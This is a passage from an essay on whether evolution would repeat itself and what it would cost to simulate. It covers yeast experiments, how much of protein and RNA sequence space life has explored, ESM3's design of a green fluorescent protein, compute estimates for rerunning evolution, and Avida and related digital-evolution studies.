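A comparison of two yeasts extends these results to whole organisms with very different ancestors. N'Guessan, Wang and colleagues evolved fission yeast for 10,000 generations under the same conditions as an earlier experiment on budding yeast, the species used to make bread and beer (*Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts*, 2026). The two species share about 4,500 of their roughly 6,000 genes. Five of the fifteen populations were lost to contamination or pipetting errors.

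All ten surviving populations became fitter, often in similar ways. The most common change was in how they process sugar, which made them less dependent on oxygen, which was scarce in the unshaken, covered wells. The budding yeast had not made this change, and its repeated mutations had mostly involved other genes. The fission yeast populations also resembled each other more clearly in which genes were active than in which had mutated. Comparing only two species can't show which part of their history made the difference. One possible explanation is that the wells were a harder environment for fission yeast, because it does poorly without oxygen.

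A 2018 review by Blount and colleagues found that, across many experiments, populations that start out identical usually reach similar overall fitness but differ more in the traits that produce it, and still more in their genes and mutations. Repeatability also declines as the ancestors become less closely related. On four Caribbean islands, related lizards have repeatedly evolved the same body types, such as short legs for living on twigs. But woodpeckers dig grubs out of wood with their beaks, while the aye-aye, a lemur, uses a long finger.

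A simple model suggests when the genes should be repeatable too. Jiang, Pennell and Sallan (2026), in *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence*, suppose that n regulatory genes influence d traits, each in proportion to its activity. If X is the list of the genes' activities, C is a table of their effects and z is the best set of traits, then evolution has to find an X for which

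CX = z.

This is d equations with n unknowns. There is normally one solution if d equals n, but there are usually infinitely many if d is smaller, and different lineages can settle on different ones. In simulations with 50 regulatory genes, lineages with different ancestors became more alike in gene activity as selection acted on more traits. The genes behind a complicated organ could therefore be more predictable than those behind a simple one, which might explain why eyes that evolved separately share some of the same regulatory genes. The effect was weaker when the table C could also evolve, as it presumably can in nature. The BCL-2 experiment fits the model's case of selection on few traits, because the protein had to do very little to survive selection and many sets of mutations were sufficient.

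### What a simulator could predict

A simulator is most likely to get broad outcomes right. It could predict that bacteria in a constant environment will become fitter, quickly at first and then more slowly, because this happened in all twelve flasks. It could also predict that a protein under strong selection will gain a function that a few mutations can provide. A new ability such as growth on citrate is harder to predict, since it may depend on a five-letter gap in the DNA or on how often somebody changes the liquid. For the exact mutations, the simulator could mostly give only odds.

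The main difficulty is finding out how fast every possible mutant grows, not simulating the number of cells. If a simulator had those growth rates, it could use 1,000 operations on each of the 10^14 cells in Minnich and Hovde's estimate and need only 10^17 in total. A supercomputer that performs 10^18 operations per second would finish in a tenth of a second. But because of epistasis, the growth rates can't be worked out from the effects of the 14 million single-letter changes alone, and there are 10^14 pairs of changes and more than 10^20 triples.

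Calculating the growth rates from the motion of molecules would take enormous computing power. A bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram. Based on the earlier estimate for simulating water, the same supercomputer would need about a century to simulate one second of one cell's life. Bostrom's planet-sized computer could simulate 3 × 10^14 cells in real time, but a model of simple moving bodies would leave out the chemistry that keeps a cell alive.

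If the simulation had accurate growth rates, speed would be most useful for sampling. One success in twelve flasks is consistent with a true chance of about 0.2 to 38 percent. A million simulated flasks would estimate that chance to within about a tenth of a percentage point, but they could not identify which of Lenski's twelve flasks would turn cloudy.

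## Proteins and RNA: how much of the space life has tried

Lenski's experiment has run for decades in twelve flasks, while evolution has run for about four billion years across the planet, with around 10^30 bacterial cells alive at a time. If evolution has already produced every protein that works, a simulator would have no new ones to find, and a rerun of evolution might end with much the same proteins. If it has produced only a tiny share of them, most are still undiscovered, and the ones in living things may depend on where evolution happened to start.

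### Two limits on the number of proteins tried

Dryden and colleagues defend the first view. To estimate an upper limit, they assume 10^30 bacteria with 10^4 genes each, treat all 10^34 genes as different, and suppose that evolution turns each one into a completely new gene every year. Over four billion years, this gives 4 × 10^43 protein sequences.

Their lower limit of 4 × 10^21 sequences assumes 10^9 bacterial species, each with 1,000 sequences of its own and one generation a year. They write that only one sequence per species changes in each generation, but that would give 4 × 10^18. Reaching 4 × 10^21 requires all 1,000 to change.

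Both limits are far below the 20^100 possible sequences of a 100-unit protein, so the argument depends on reducing that number. Dryden and colleagues point out that many amino acids can replace one another without changing how a protein folds. In the simplest models, all that matters is whether each unit attracts or repels water, which leaves 2^100 sequences, or about 10^30. If only 33 units on the surface matter, about 10^10 remain. Many proteins also consist of modules as short as 50 units.

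They conclude that life could have tried all, or virtually all, of the sequences in each row of this table:

| Units in the chain | Kinds of amino acid | Possible sequences | Limit used | Sequences divided by limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 20 | 8.6 × 10^42 | Upper | 0.2 |
| 50 | 8 | 1.4 × 10^45 | Upper | 36 |
| 100 | 3 | 5.2 × 10^47 | Upper | 13,000 |
| 33 | 5 | 1.2 × 10^23 | Lower | 29 |
| 50 | 3 | 7.2 × 10^23 | Lower | 180 |

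Only the first row fits within its limit. These errors alone do not defeat the argument, since the upper limit would still cover 50-unit chains with seven kinds of amino acid or 100-unit chains with two, but the assumptions are a bigger problem.

Genes change slowly. *Descent from a common ancestor restricts exploration of protein sequence space* (Isakova, Streltsova and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of about one amino acid change per site since the last common ancestor of all present life. A mutant protein usually differs from its parent by a single amino acid, and many cells make the same change independently. An enormous number of mutations can therefore produce only close variants of proteins that already work.

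The argument for a smaller alphabet is more convincing for folding than for function. Dryden and colleagues cite a group of bacterial enzymes that recognise short stretches of DNA. The part that recognises the DNA is about 150 amino acids long, and its thousands of known versions have almost no sequence in common. This shows that very different proteins can do similar jobs, but not that similar amino acids are interchangeable within a particular protein. In the BCL-2 experiment, mutations that gave one protein a new function failed to do so in most of its relatives. Trying one sequence therefore doesn't test all the others with the same pattern of water-attracting amino acids.

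In a more direct test that Isakova and colleagues cite, about one in 10^11 random chains of 80 amino acids could bind ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. About 10^104 chains of that length are possible, so around 10^93 should bind ATP, some 10^49 times Dryden's upper limit. Rough calculations for 18 other proteins give between 10^9 and 10^122 working sequences each, so evolution could have tried every version of some proteins but only a negligible share of others.

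A weaker version of Dryden's claim could still be true. Natural proteins seem to fold in only a few thousand basic ways, and evolution may have found most of these, and most of the functions life needs, without trying most sequences. It would then have found good enough outcomes without listing them all. The results would still be contingent, though. Dryden and colleagues say that many routes lead to useful proteins, so two runs of evolution could produce different proteins for the same job.

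### Descent from one starting point

Isakova and colleagues measured how widely natural proteins have spread. They took thousands of protein families from vertebrates and bacteria, where a family consists of the versions of one protein in different species. For each family they counted N(r), the number of pairs of sequences that differ at no more than r sites. If the sequences lay along a line, N(r) would grow in proportion to r, and if they covered a surface, it would grow as r². In general

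N(r) ∝ r^D,

where D is the number of dimensions the family occupies. If the two most different members differ at R sites, the family occupies a volume of roughly R^D sequences. The researchers expressed this volume as an equivalent number of free sites, d, each open to all 20 amino acids:

20^d = R^D.

For example, 11 sites with five choices each allow about as many sequences as six sites with 20 choices each, so d would be about six.

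Real protein families have few free sites, some only about one. A typical family in the Gammaproteobacteria, a group of bacteria whose common ancestor lived about 1.5 billion years ago, has five to eight. Across all bacteria and archaea, most families have 10 to 16. By comparison, a protein with 300 sites and four acceptable amino acids at each would have about 139.

To find the cause, the researchers simulated proteins evolving along family trees. At any moment, the model allowed a fixed share of the possible amino acid changes and forbade the rest. To represent epistasis, the model included the possibility that each change would make some allowed changes forbidden and some forbidden ones allowed.

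Stricter selection reduced the number of free sites, but only enough to explain why a family has one instead of two, not why it has two instead of 200. Epistasis also had a small effect. It blocked many immediate changes but opened routes to distant sequences over longer periods. The shape of the tree mattered more, because lineages that separate early have more time to diverge. Even when every lineage split from the ancestor at once, though, the simulated proteins stayed far below the maximum.

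They reached it only when the researchers dropped the common ancestor and drew sequences at random from all those the model allowed. Two related sequences match at more sites than random ones would by chance, because they inherited many of the same amino acids. In the model, this inherited similarity disappears after about nine changes per site. If one change per site took four billion years, the other eight would take more than 30 billion, and the Sun will end life on Earth long before then.

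Isakova and colleagues estimate that the Gammaproteobacteria have explored on average about 10^-64 of the working sequences in a protein family, and that all bacteria and archaea have explored only about 10^8 times as much. The exact fractions are unreliable because the model assumes that the share of allowed changes is the same everywhere, but working sequences are much rarer far from natural proteins. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption exaggerates the unexplored space.

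But the conclusion holds even if the model greatly overestimates how many sequences work. For DnaA, a protein that starts the copying of bacterial DNA, the model allows about 10^36 sequences beyond those that one order of bacteria has explored. If only one in 10^20 of them worked, there would still be 10^16 untried working versions.

The measurements cover only proteins that survive today. Extinct versions probably don't fill the gap, since they descended from the same ancestors and had no more time to diverge. Different families probably started in different places, and new genes occasionally arise from DNA that did not code for a protein. Evolution has therefore explored many small regions of protein space. The position of each region depends on where its family started, which is Beatty's second kind of contingency on a scale of billions of years.

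### Common shapes in a small sample of RNA

A tiny sample can still contain most of the typical outcomes. RNA is a chain of four kinds of unit, and it folds back on itself where units pair up. For short chains, a computer can quickly predict the pattern of pairs, which largely determines the molecule's shape. Researchers can therefore compare every genetic sequence (the genotype) with the form or function it produces (the phenotype).

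*The arrival of the frequent* (2014) reports that the 1.1 × 10^12 possible RNA sequences of 20 units fold into only 11,219 shapes. The average is about 100 million sequences per shape, but the most common shape has about ten billion times as many as the rarest, according to the review *From genotypes to organisms* (2020).

Suppose a fraction f of all sequences fold into a certain shape. The probability that N random sequences all miss it is

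(1 − f)^N ≈ e^(−fN).

A sample of a million sequences will almost certainly include a shape that one sequence in 100,000 produces, but it has only a 0.1 percent chance of including a shape that one in a billion produces.

Dingle, Ghaddar and colleagues (2021), in *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace*, compared random sequences with natural non-coding RNA, which does a job in the cell directly instead of carrying instructions for a protein. They used software to predict the shapes of both, then grouped shapes with the same broad arrangement of paired stretches, using finer groups for the two shortest sequence lengths.

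| Units in the chain | Random sequences | Possible broad shapes | Shapes found in nature | Natural shapes also in the random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 million | about 10^4 | 18 | 18 |
| 55 | 5 million | about 10^7 | 63 | 63 |
| 70 | 1 million | about 10^6 | 16 | 16 |
| 85 | 1 million | about 10^8 | 25 | 24 |
| 100 | 1 million | about 10^9 | 35 | 35 |
| 126 | 1 million | about 10^12 | 68 | 68 |

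There are about 7 × 10^75 sequences of 126 units, so the sample of a million contained roughly one in every 10^70. It still included all 68 natural shapes. If all 10^12 possible shapes had been equally common, the sample would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of including any particular one. Shapes that were common in the random samples were also common in nature, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.95 on a logarithmic scale.

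This is because mutations act on sequences rather than directly on shapes. *The structure of the genotype-phenotype map strongly constrains the evolution* (2015) likewise argues that natural RNA resembles a random sample of sequences, not a random sample of shapes. A shape that many sequences fold into appears repeatedly, while a better but rarer one may never appear for selection to favour. Dingle and colleagues think selection mostly improves the sequence once a good enough shape has appeared.

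They predict that a rerun of evolution would produce broadly the same RNA shapes. Dryden's prediction that life's molecules would be similar may therefore hold for RNA shapes, but for a different reason. Evolution would find the same shapes because they are common, even after trying almost none of the sequences.

The same software predicted the shapes of both natural and random RNA, so its errors could make them look more alike than they are. But the researchers got similar results with a second database, whose shapes come mostly from comparing related natural sequences.

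Random sampling captures broad shapes more easily than fine detail. For 55-unit RNA, finding all the natural shapes took about 10^4 random sequences when shapes were grouped most coarsely and 10^7 when they were grouped most finely. *Random and Natural Non-Coding RNA Have Similar Structural Motif Patterns* extends the comparison to chains of up to 3,000 units. It finds small differences in the numbers of bulges, loops and bonds, which are enough for machine learning to tell larger natural RNAs from random ones fairly accurately. Having the right broad shape also doesn't guarantee that an RNA will work. Many sequences fold into the clover-leaf shape of transfer RNA, which helps cells build proteins, but few of them could do its job.

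Sampling also misses rare shapes. The five million random 55-unit sequences produced only 183 of the roughly ten million possible broad shapes. The sample size needed to find a shape is inversely proportional to the shape's frequency, so a computer a million times faster can find shapes a million times rarer. That would make a large difference for 20-unit RNA, where shape frequencies span ten powers of ten, but a much smaller one for 100-unit RNA, where they span more than 50.

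### ESM3 and the 500 million years

Proteins with demanding functions are much too rare to find by random sampling. A protein language model narrows the search by learning from natural proteins. During training, some of each protein's amino acids are hidden, and the model predicts them from the rest. It can then fill in the missing amino acids of a protein that has never existed.

In *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2024), Hayes, Rao and colleagues introduced ESM3, which does this for a protein's structure and function as well as its sequence. They trained the largest version on 2.78 billion natural proteins, using about 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations). They used a smaller version to design a new green fluorescent protein (GFP). The best-known GFP comes from a jellyfish, and biologists use it to make parts of cells glow. Its light comes from three amino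 acids that react with one another inside a barrel-shaped structure, and a few random mutations usually stop the glow.

The researchers asked ESM3 for a protein of 229 amino acids. They specified seven of the amino acids and the positions of 16 in the structure, most of them near the light-emitting centre, and left the rest to the model. ESM3 generated 38,000 structures, and the researchers kept the 24,000 that best preserved the centre. ESM3 then produced about 92,000 sequences for those structures. Refining the best 320 gave 67,000 designs, and the researchers made and tested 88 of them in bacteria.

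About 17 of the 88 glowed measurably, according to *Multimodal diffusion for joint design of protein sequence and structure*. One of these was very different from any known fluorescent protein, but it was 50 times dimmer than natural GFPs and took a week to develop its glow. ESM3 generated another 6,300 designs starting from this protein, and the researchers tested 90. Several were about as bright as natural GFPs, and the team named the best one esmGFP. EvolutionaryScale's announcement, *ESM3*, gives 96 tests in each round, the number of wells on a laboratory plate.

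The closest known protein to esmGFP is tagRFP, an engineered protein that has the same amino acid at 58 percent of sites and differs at the other 96. The closest natural protein matches esmGFP at 53 percent of sites. About 10^189 sequences differ from tagRFP at 96 sites, so finding one that glows after testing 178 designs is impressive. However, the researchers guided the search by specifying the light-emitting centre and ranking the designs partly by their similarity to 71 natural GFPs.

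Hayes and colleagues calculated the 500 million years separately. They took GFPs from six species of corals and their relatives, and compared each pair's similarity with the evolutionary time between the species. They counted this time as twice the age of the species' last common ancestor, because both lineages had been changing since then. They then fitted a straight line to the pairs and read off the time that corresponds to a similarity of 58 percent. By this estimate, two natural GFPs this different would typically have had a common ancestor a little over 250 million years ago.

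ESM3 found one protein that was good enough, esmGFP, but it did not sample or predict the paths of evolution. Hayes and colleagues call the model an evolutionary simulator because it has to learn which changes evolution permits in order to predict hidden amino acids, and it may well have learned a lot about that. But a simulation of evolutionary history would follow a population through mutation and selection, and would show which proteins came first, how long each change took and how often another run ended the same way. ESM3's intermediate designs did not have to keep any animal alive, and nothing in the result suggests that a coral would ever evolve esmGFP.

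### Designs far from natural proteins

If natural proteins occupy such small regions, a model that learns only from them may not work well outside those regions. The databases also cover natural proteins unevenly. Arcadia Science's *The known protein universe is phylogenetically biased* (2024) examined 214 million proteins in a database of predicted structures. Of the 77 major branches of life in its analysis, 25 had no proteins in the database. A review, *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*, notes that ESM3's designs are often biased towards known families.

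Subramanian, Martinez and colleagues used specially trained language models to look for natural folds among sequences unlike any in nature (*Unexplored regions of the protein sequence-structure map revealed at scale*, 2025). *Rapid discovery of new-to-nature protein domains by novelty-first forcing of language models* reports that language models can also propose folds outside the known families. According to *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026), the general-purpose models Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 predict amino acids in little-studied protein families about as well as specialised models do. Those families are natural, so this does not test the models on sequences that evolution never reached.

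*Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models* (2026) predicted properties of proteins from what the models had learned. The predictions were generally worse for artificial proteins than for sets that included many small variations on natural ones.

*Co-Generative De Novo Functional Protein Design* (2026) reports attempts to design proteins that combine several functions. For 76 natural combinations held back from training, at most 14.5 percent of the attempts matched the requested combination exactly. For combinations that do not occur in nature, no design met all the requirements. The second result is harder to interpret, because some of those combinations may be impossible for any protein.

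Isakova and colleagues point out that many laboratory tests of distant designs check only whether the protein folds and dissolves. Most tests of function have been for binding to other molecules, which is easier to achieve than complex enzyme activity. They suggest moving outwards in steps by measuring many variants of a known protein, using the results to design a more distant one, and then measuring variants of that.

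The GFP project took one such step. The researchers chose the dim protein as the starting point for the second round only after seeing which designs glowed, because the model had not identified it as the best one. A much faster mind could have produced the 67,000 designs almost instantly, but it would still have had to wait a day for the bacteria to grow and a week for the dim protein to develop its glow, unless it could calculate brightness accurately from the sequence.

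## Running evolution again inside a computer

ESM3 designed a new protein without simulating the history of life. Simulating that history generation by generation would take far more computation. The best-known estimate of the amount comes from a forecast of AI progress.

### Counting what nervous systems compute

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation animals' nervous systems have performed since neurons evolved. Nuño Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, reproduces the calculation. Neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or 10^16 seconds in round figures. For most of that time the typical animal was tiny, so Cotra used the nematode, a small worm, as the average ancestor. She assumed that 10^21 of these animals were alive at any moment and that each nervous system did the equivalent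 of 10^4 FLOP per second. Together they performed 10^25 FLOP per second, which gives

10^16 seconds × 10^25 FLOP per second = 10^41 FLOP.

Larger brains barely change the total. By Cotra's figures, today's human population performs about 7 × 10^24 FLOP per second, slightly less than the worms, and humans have numbered in the billions for only about two centuries.

The choice of neuron model matters much more. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) estimated that the world's insects have about 10^24 neurons at any time, and all animals together about 10^25. A very simple neuron model takes about 1,000 FLOP to simulate one second, so simulating 10^25 neurons for a billion years would take 3 × 10^44 FLOP. A model with realistic electrical behaviour takes 1.2 million FLOP per simulated second, which raises the total to about 4 × 10^47.

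Cotra wanted to forecast when developers could afford to train an AI with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution. If their methods were at least as efficient as natural selection, 10^41 FLOP should be enough. She did not intend the figure as an estimate of the computation needed to replay history. According to a summary by the research group Epoch AI, it was the highest of her six estimates, and she gave it a weight of only 10 percent.

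The figure now looks far too high as a guide to building AI. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, cite an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. That is about two seconds of evolution by Cotra's count. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of her forecast, reports that the computation available for training has grown about 3.6-fold a year. If the largest training runs have grown at that rate since GPT-4, those of late 2026 would use roughly 2 × 10^27 FLOP, or between three and four minutes of evolution.

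AI developers can manage with so little partly because their models learn from what people have already written. Shulman and Bostrom also argue that evolution was an inefficient way to produce intelligence. Much of the selection was for other things, such as resistance to parasites, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. They thought an engineer who avoided such waste might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Someone who wants to know what else could have evolved can't make these savings, because they need to simulate the parasites too.

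### The world around the neurons

Neurons respond to what an animal senses, so a simulator also has to compute the animal's surroundings. Sempere compares this to the Go program AlphaGo, which has to track the board as well as run its network. He was unsure how detailed the simulated world would have to be. The least demanding option he suggested was the video game Minecraft, which needs hardware capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second, and the most demanding was a whole Earth with an atmosphere as detailed as in weather models.

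Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running the hardware for Minecraft, or for one particular atmospheric model, throughout evolutionary time would take between 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP. Either amount is negligible next to Cotra's total of 10^41 FLOP. But neither simulation is detailed enough for a worm, which has to find bacteria within a few millimetres. The boxes in a global weather model are kilometres wide. Simulating each worm's surroundings at just 10^4 FLOP per second would double Cotra's total.

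Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to work out the least detailed world in which human intelligence could evolve, and gave up. One idea was to include only what human senses can detect, but that would leave out the microbes that influenced human evolution.

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, by a blogger who writes as meanderingmoose, avoids the choice by simulating molecules. The post argues that neurons deserve no special treatment, since natural selection acts on whole organisms in their environment and what evolves is their DNA. It allows 10^28 atoms for each of 10^10 people, then multiplies by a million to cover other life and the surroundings. At one FLOP per atom per second, this gives

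10^28 × 10^10 × 10^6 × 10^16 = 10^60 FLOP.

(The post gives 10^70, but Ahuja and Schmidt treat that as a mistake.) One FLOP per atom per second is extremely low. Simulating the same atoms at the rate assumed earlier for water would take about 3 × 10^76 FLOP.

### Estimates from energy

Another approach starts from the energy that reaches the Earth. The Landauer limit is the smallest amount of energy that a computer must give off as heat when it erases one bit of information:

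E = kT ln 2.

Here T is the temperature in kelvins, or degrees above absolute zero, and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvins, roughly the temperature of the Earth's surface, the limit is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

Ahuja and Schmidt describe Ege Erdil's estimate, which is based on this limit. The Earth receives and radiates about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, enough to erase about 1.4 × 10^45 bits at 300 kelvins. Erdil divided this by 100 to 1,000 because each FLOP in evolution probably required that many bit erasures. He divided it by another 10^4 to 10^5 because real systems use much more energy than the limit, and by a further 100 to 1,000 because most of the energy played no part in evolution. This leaves between 10^34 and 10^37 FLOP a year. Erdil chose 10^36, or 10^45 FLOP over a billion years.

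Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the Landauer limit with the efficiency of a human body, measured as the FLOP its brain performs per joule of food. They reasoned that a body gets more computation out of a joule than the Earth does on average, so the result, about 2 × 10^40 FLOP, should be an upper limit.

This figure deserves little weight. A body that uses 100 watts to run a brain at 10^15 FLOP per second gets 10^13 FLOP from each joule. At that efficiency, a billion years of the Earth's energy would yield about 4 × 10^46 FLOP, two million times that figure.

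| What the estimate counts | FLOP for one run | Compared with a 2026 training run | Time at 10^30 FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth's energy, at the efficiency of a human body | 2 × 10^40 | 10^13 times | 630 years |
| Nervous systems (Cotra) | 10^41 | 5 × 10^13 times | 3,200 years |
| The Earth's energy, starting from the Landauer limit | 10^45 | 5 × 10^17 times | 32 million years |
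| Molecules | 10^60 | 5 × 10^32 times | 3 × 10^22 years |

A machine that performs 10^30 FLOP per second would equal a trillion of today's fastest supercomputers, at about 10^18 each. It would still need 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years, for one run at Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP. Bostrom's planet-sized computer, at 10^42 operations per second, would finish that run in a tenth of a second. The same computer would need about 32 billion years for the molecular run, more than twice the age of the universe.

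The estimates differ mainly in what they leave out. Cotra's includes neurons but no bodies or surroundings, while the molecular one includes every atom within its limits. The energy estimates cover the information that natural processes could have handled, but a computer may need to handle much more to imitate them. Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself. The factor of 10^19 between 10^41 and 10^60 therefore depends on coarse-graining, and nobody knows how much detail a simulation could omit and still produce a realistic history.

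### Many runs from a shared past

Each run produces only one history, so a simulator needs many runs to find out how often eyes or large brains evolve. About 1,000 runs would be enough to estimate each percentage to within roughly three points, and by Cotra's estimate they would take 10^44 FLOP.

The runs don't all have to start at the beginning. A computer can save the state of the simulated world at some point, then restart from there with different random mutations, much as Lenski's team restarts its bacteria from frozen samples. If a full run costs C and a share f of the history comes after the restart, n outcomes cost

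C × (1 + (n − 1)f)

instead of nC. For example, the human and chimpanzee lineages separated about six million years ago, which is 1 percent of the time since the first neurons. If the computation were spread evenly over time, 1,000 versions of those six million years would take about 1.1 × 10^42 FLOP, roughly a ninetieth of the cost of 1,000 full runs. The machine from the table would need 35,000 years instead of 3.2 million.

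All 1,000 versions would share the same earlier accidents, though. They could show whether apes like our ancestors tend to evolve into something like humans, but not whether apes tend to evolve in the first place. To test that, the simulator has to restart from an earlier point, which saves less computation.

Saving states doesn't prevent combinatorial explosion either. Suppose a history splits in two at regular intervals and the computer follows both branches each time. After k splits there are 2^k histories. Computing each from the start takes (k + 1) × 2^k intervals of simulation, while saving every state reduces this to 2^(k+1) − 1. With 100 splits, saving cuts the work about 50-fold, but 2.5 × 10^30 intervals remain. Half of them come after the last split, where each interval belongs to only one history and saving can't reduce the work. A simulator would therefore have to sample branches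 at random.

### Why our existence says little about the odds

The evolution of intelligence on Earth doesn't show that a run at 10^41 FLOP would produce it too. Shulman and Bostrom explain that everyone who asks how likely intelligence is to evolve lives on a planet where it did, whether it evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000. We therefore can't tell from Earth's history which is true, unless observers should reason about their own existence in a particular way.

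Philosophers disagree about how observers should reason from their own existence. In one example, a fair coin toss determines whether ten people are created, in rooms 1 to 10 (heads), or 1,000 people, in rooms 1 to 1,000 (tails). You wake up and learn that your room number is ten or lower. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of the group that exists. A room number of ten or lower was certain given heads but had a 1 percent chance given tails, so the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of heads. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence that more people exist. This makes tails 100 times likelier than heads before you learn your room number, so afterwards the two are equally likely.

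The self-indication assumption overwhelmingly favours the view that intelligence is fairly easy to evolve, since there would then be many more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no biology. Under the self-sampling assumption, the fact that we evolved is not evidence of how easily intelligence evolves, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere in the history of life.

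Convergent evolution provides some evidence of how much luck intelligence required. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses separately evolved good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants are clever too. The step from a simple nervous system to a fairly complex brain therefore probably didn't take extraordinary luck. But all these animals inherited neurons from that common ancestor, and only one lineage reached human-level intelligence. Luck could still have played a large part before that ancestor lived, or in the step from octopus-level to human-level intelligence.

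The timing of evolution provides another clue. The economist Robin Hanson compares it to opening a series of locks by trial and error within an hour. If we hear only about the people who succeed, a lock that usually takes ten hours and one that usually takes a million years will appear to have taken about the same time, because both had to open within the hour. In this model, the share of successes that come by time t, out of a total time T, is

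(t/T)^n,

where n is the number of hard steps, those that would usually take longer than the time available. If the Earth will be habitable for about 5.5 billion years in total and intelligence took 4.4 billion, seven hard steps would mean that only 21 percent of successful planets got there as early as we did. With 20 steps, it would be about 1 percent. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there were probably fewer than eight.

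Even if evolving intelligence takes only a few hard steps, the odds could still be poor, because a single step could be almost impossible. If a run has probability p of producing intelligence, one success takes an average of 10^41/p FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt report a rough calculation by Erdil that allows for up to a million-fold increase, to 10^47 FLOP, but the calculation relies on Hanson's model of how often civilizations arise.

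A simulator can keep its Sun stable and let evolution continue beyond the time the Earth has. As long as success remains unlikely, the chance of completing n hard steps in a run of length t grows as t^n. With six hard steps, making one run ten times longer raises the chance of success by a factor of about a million, while doing ten separate runs raises it only by a factor of about ten. Longer runs would help to find intelligence at all, but not to learn how often it evolves on a planet with the Earth's limited time.

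### Fifty populations in Avida

Researchers can already rerun evolution in artificial worlds using few resources. In Avida, a software platform, the organisms are short computer programs that copy themselves, with occasional errors, and compete for processor time and space. Richard Lenski, who started the experiment with twelve flasks of bacteria, used Avida with colleagues to study how complex abilities evolve. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues started each population with 3,600 copies of a program that could reproduce but do nothing else. The program had 50 instructions, chosen from 26 kinds, and 35 of the 50 did nothing.

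A program could earn extra processor time by performing any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 ones and zeros. The hardest was EQU, which compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The only one of the 26 instructions that performed logic was nand, which outputs 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five nand operations, combined in the right order with instructions that move data. Performing a function multiplied a program's speed by 2^n, where n is the smallest number of nand operations the function needs, so the simplest functions doubled the speed and EQU multiplied it by 32.

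Each population evolved for nearly 16,000 generations of the original program. The researchers varied which functions earned a reward:

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and six or seven of the others | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

Populations rewarded only for EQU never evolved it, even though they tested more programs on average than populations also rewarded for simpler functions (21.5 million against 12.2 million). There are about 5.6 × 10^70 possible programs of 50 instructions, so chance alone would rarely produce one that performs EQU. When simpler functions were rewarded, selection preserved them, and later mutations could combine and modify their parts. No single simpler function was essential, since EQU evolved at least once in every environment that left out rewards for one or two of them.

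The result shows how heavily the odds of evolving EQU depend on the environment. A simulator of real evolution would have to get the environment right for every ability that mattered. The result doesn't prove that EQU can't evolve without intermediate rewards, because zero successes in 50 is consistent with a true chance of up to about 6 percent.

The routes to EQU ranged from 51 to 721 steps, counting only those at which a program differed from its parent, though 16 well-chosen mutations would have been enough. In one population studied closely, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, 35 of them essential to the function. The mutation just before EQU appeared had cut the program's reproductive success by more than half, but when the researchers reversed it, EQU disappeared. A simulator that saved time by discarding every harmful mutation would have missed that route.

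Avida also avoids the problem that Shulman and Bostrom describe, because the researchers could see the 27 populations that failed. An observer inside one of the 23 successful populations could not have told whether the chance of success was 23 in 50 or one in a billion.

One population executed only about 10^10 instructions during the experiment, a tiny fraction of 10^41 FLOP. It needed so little computation because the programs' world consisted of little more than memory, neighbours and nine rewards. Lenski and colleagues argue that the same processes of mutation, inheritance and competition operate in Avida and in nature. That makes Avida good evidence about how selection can build complex abilities, but we can't estimate the odds of evolving eyes or brains from its odds of evolving EQU.

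### Worlds that run out of novelty

In the population examined closely, all nine functions were in place by step 306 of the 344 that led to the final program. After that, a program could still gain by copying itself more efficiently, but there were no more functions to reward. Life on Earth has kept producing new kinds of organisms and abilities for billions of years, a process researchers call open-ended evolution, and no artificial world has clearly matched it.

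Simulated evolution can run short of new things even without a fixed list of rewards. Around 1990, the biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, an earlier world of self-copying programs. It had no list of tasks, and programs competed only for memory and processor time. Parasites soon evolved that used other programs' copying instructions, followed by hosts that resisted them. But later changes were mostly variations on what had already appeared. One common explanation is that organisms in nature continually create new opportunities for others, as trees did for climbing animals and flowers did for bees, while a simulated world usually contains only the kinds of opportunity that its rules allow.

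Recent attempts use AI to look for simulated worlds that keep producing new patterns for longer. In work published in 2025, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues used an AI model trained on images and text to score whether a simulation's patterns continued to differ from its earlier ones. They tested all 262,144 rules of the same general type as the Game of Life and found some that scored higher than the Game of Life. However, the score measures only visual novelty, as rated by the model, and a pattern can keep changing its appearance without anything in it gaining a new ability.

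In 2026 Kumar and colleagues tested evolution against a changing target. They used Core War, a game in which programs share a computer's memory and try to make one another crash. A language model wrote and revised the programs, and each new champion had to compete against all the previous ones. The programs became better at beating human-written opponents they had not faced before, but programs from separate runs also behaved more and more alike. Core War has a single aim, which may favour one all-round strategy. Evolution in a world with many ways to survive might not converge in the same way.

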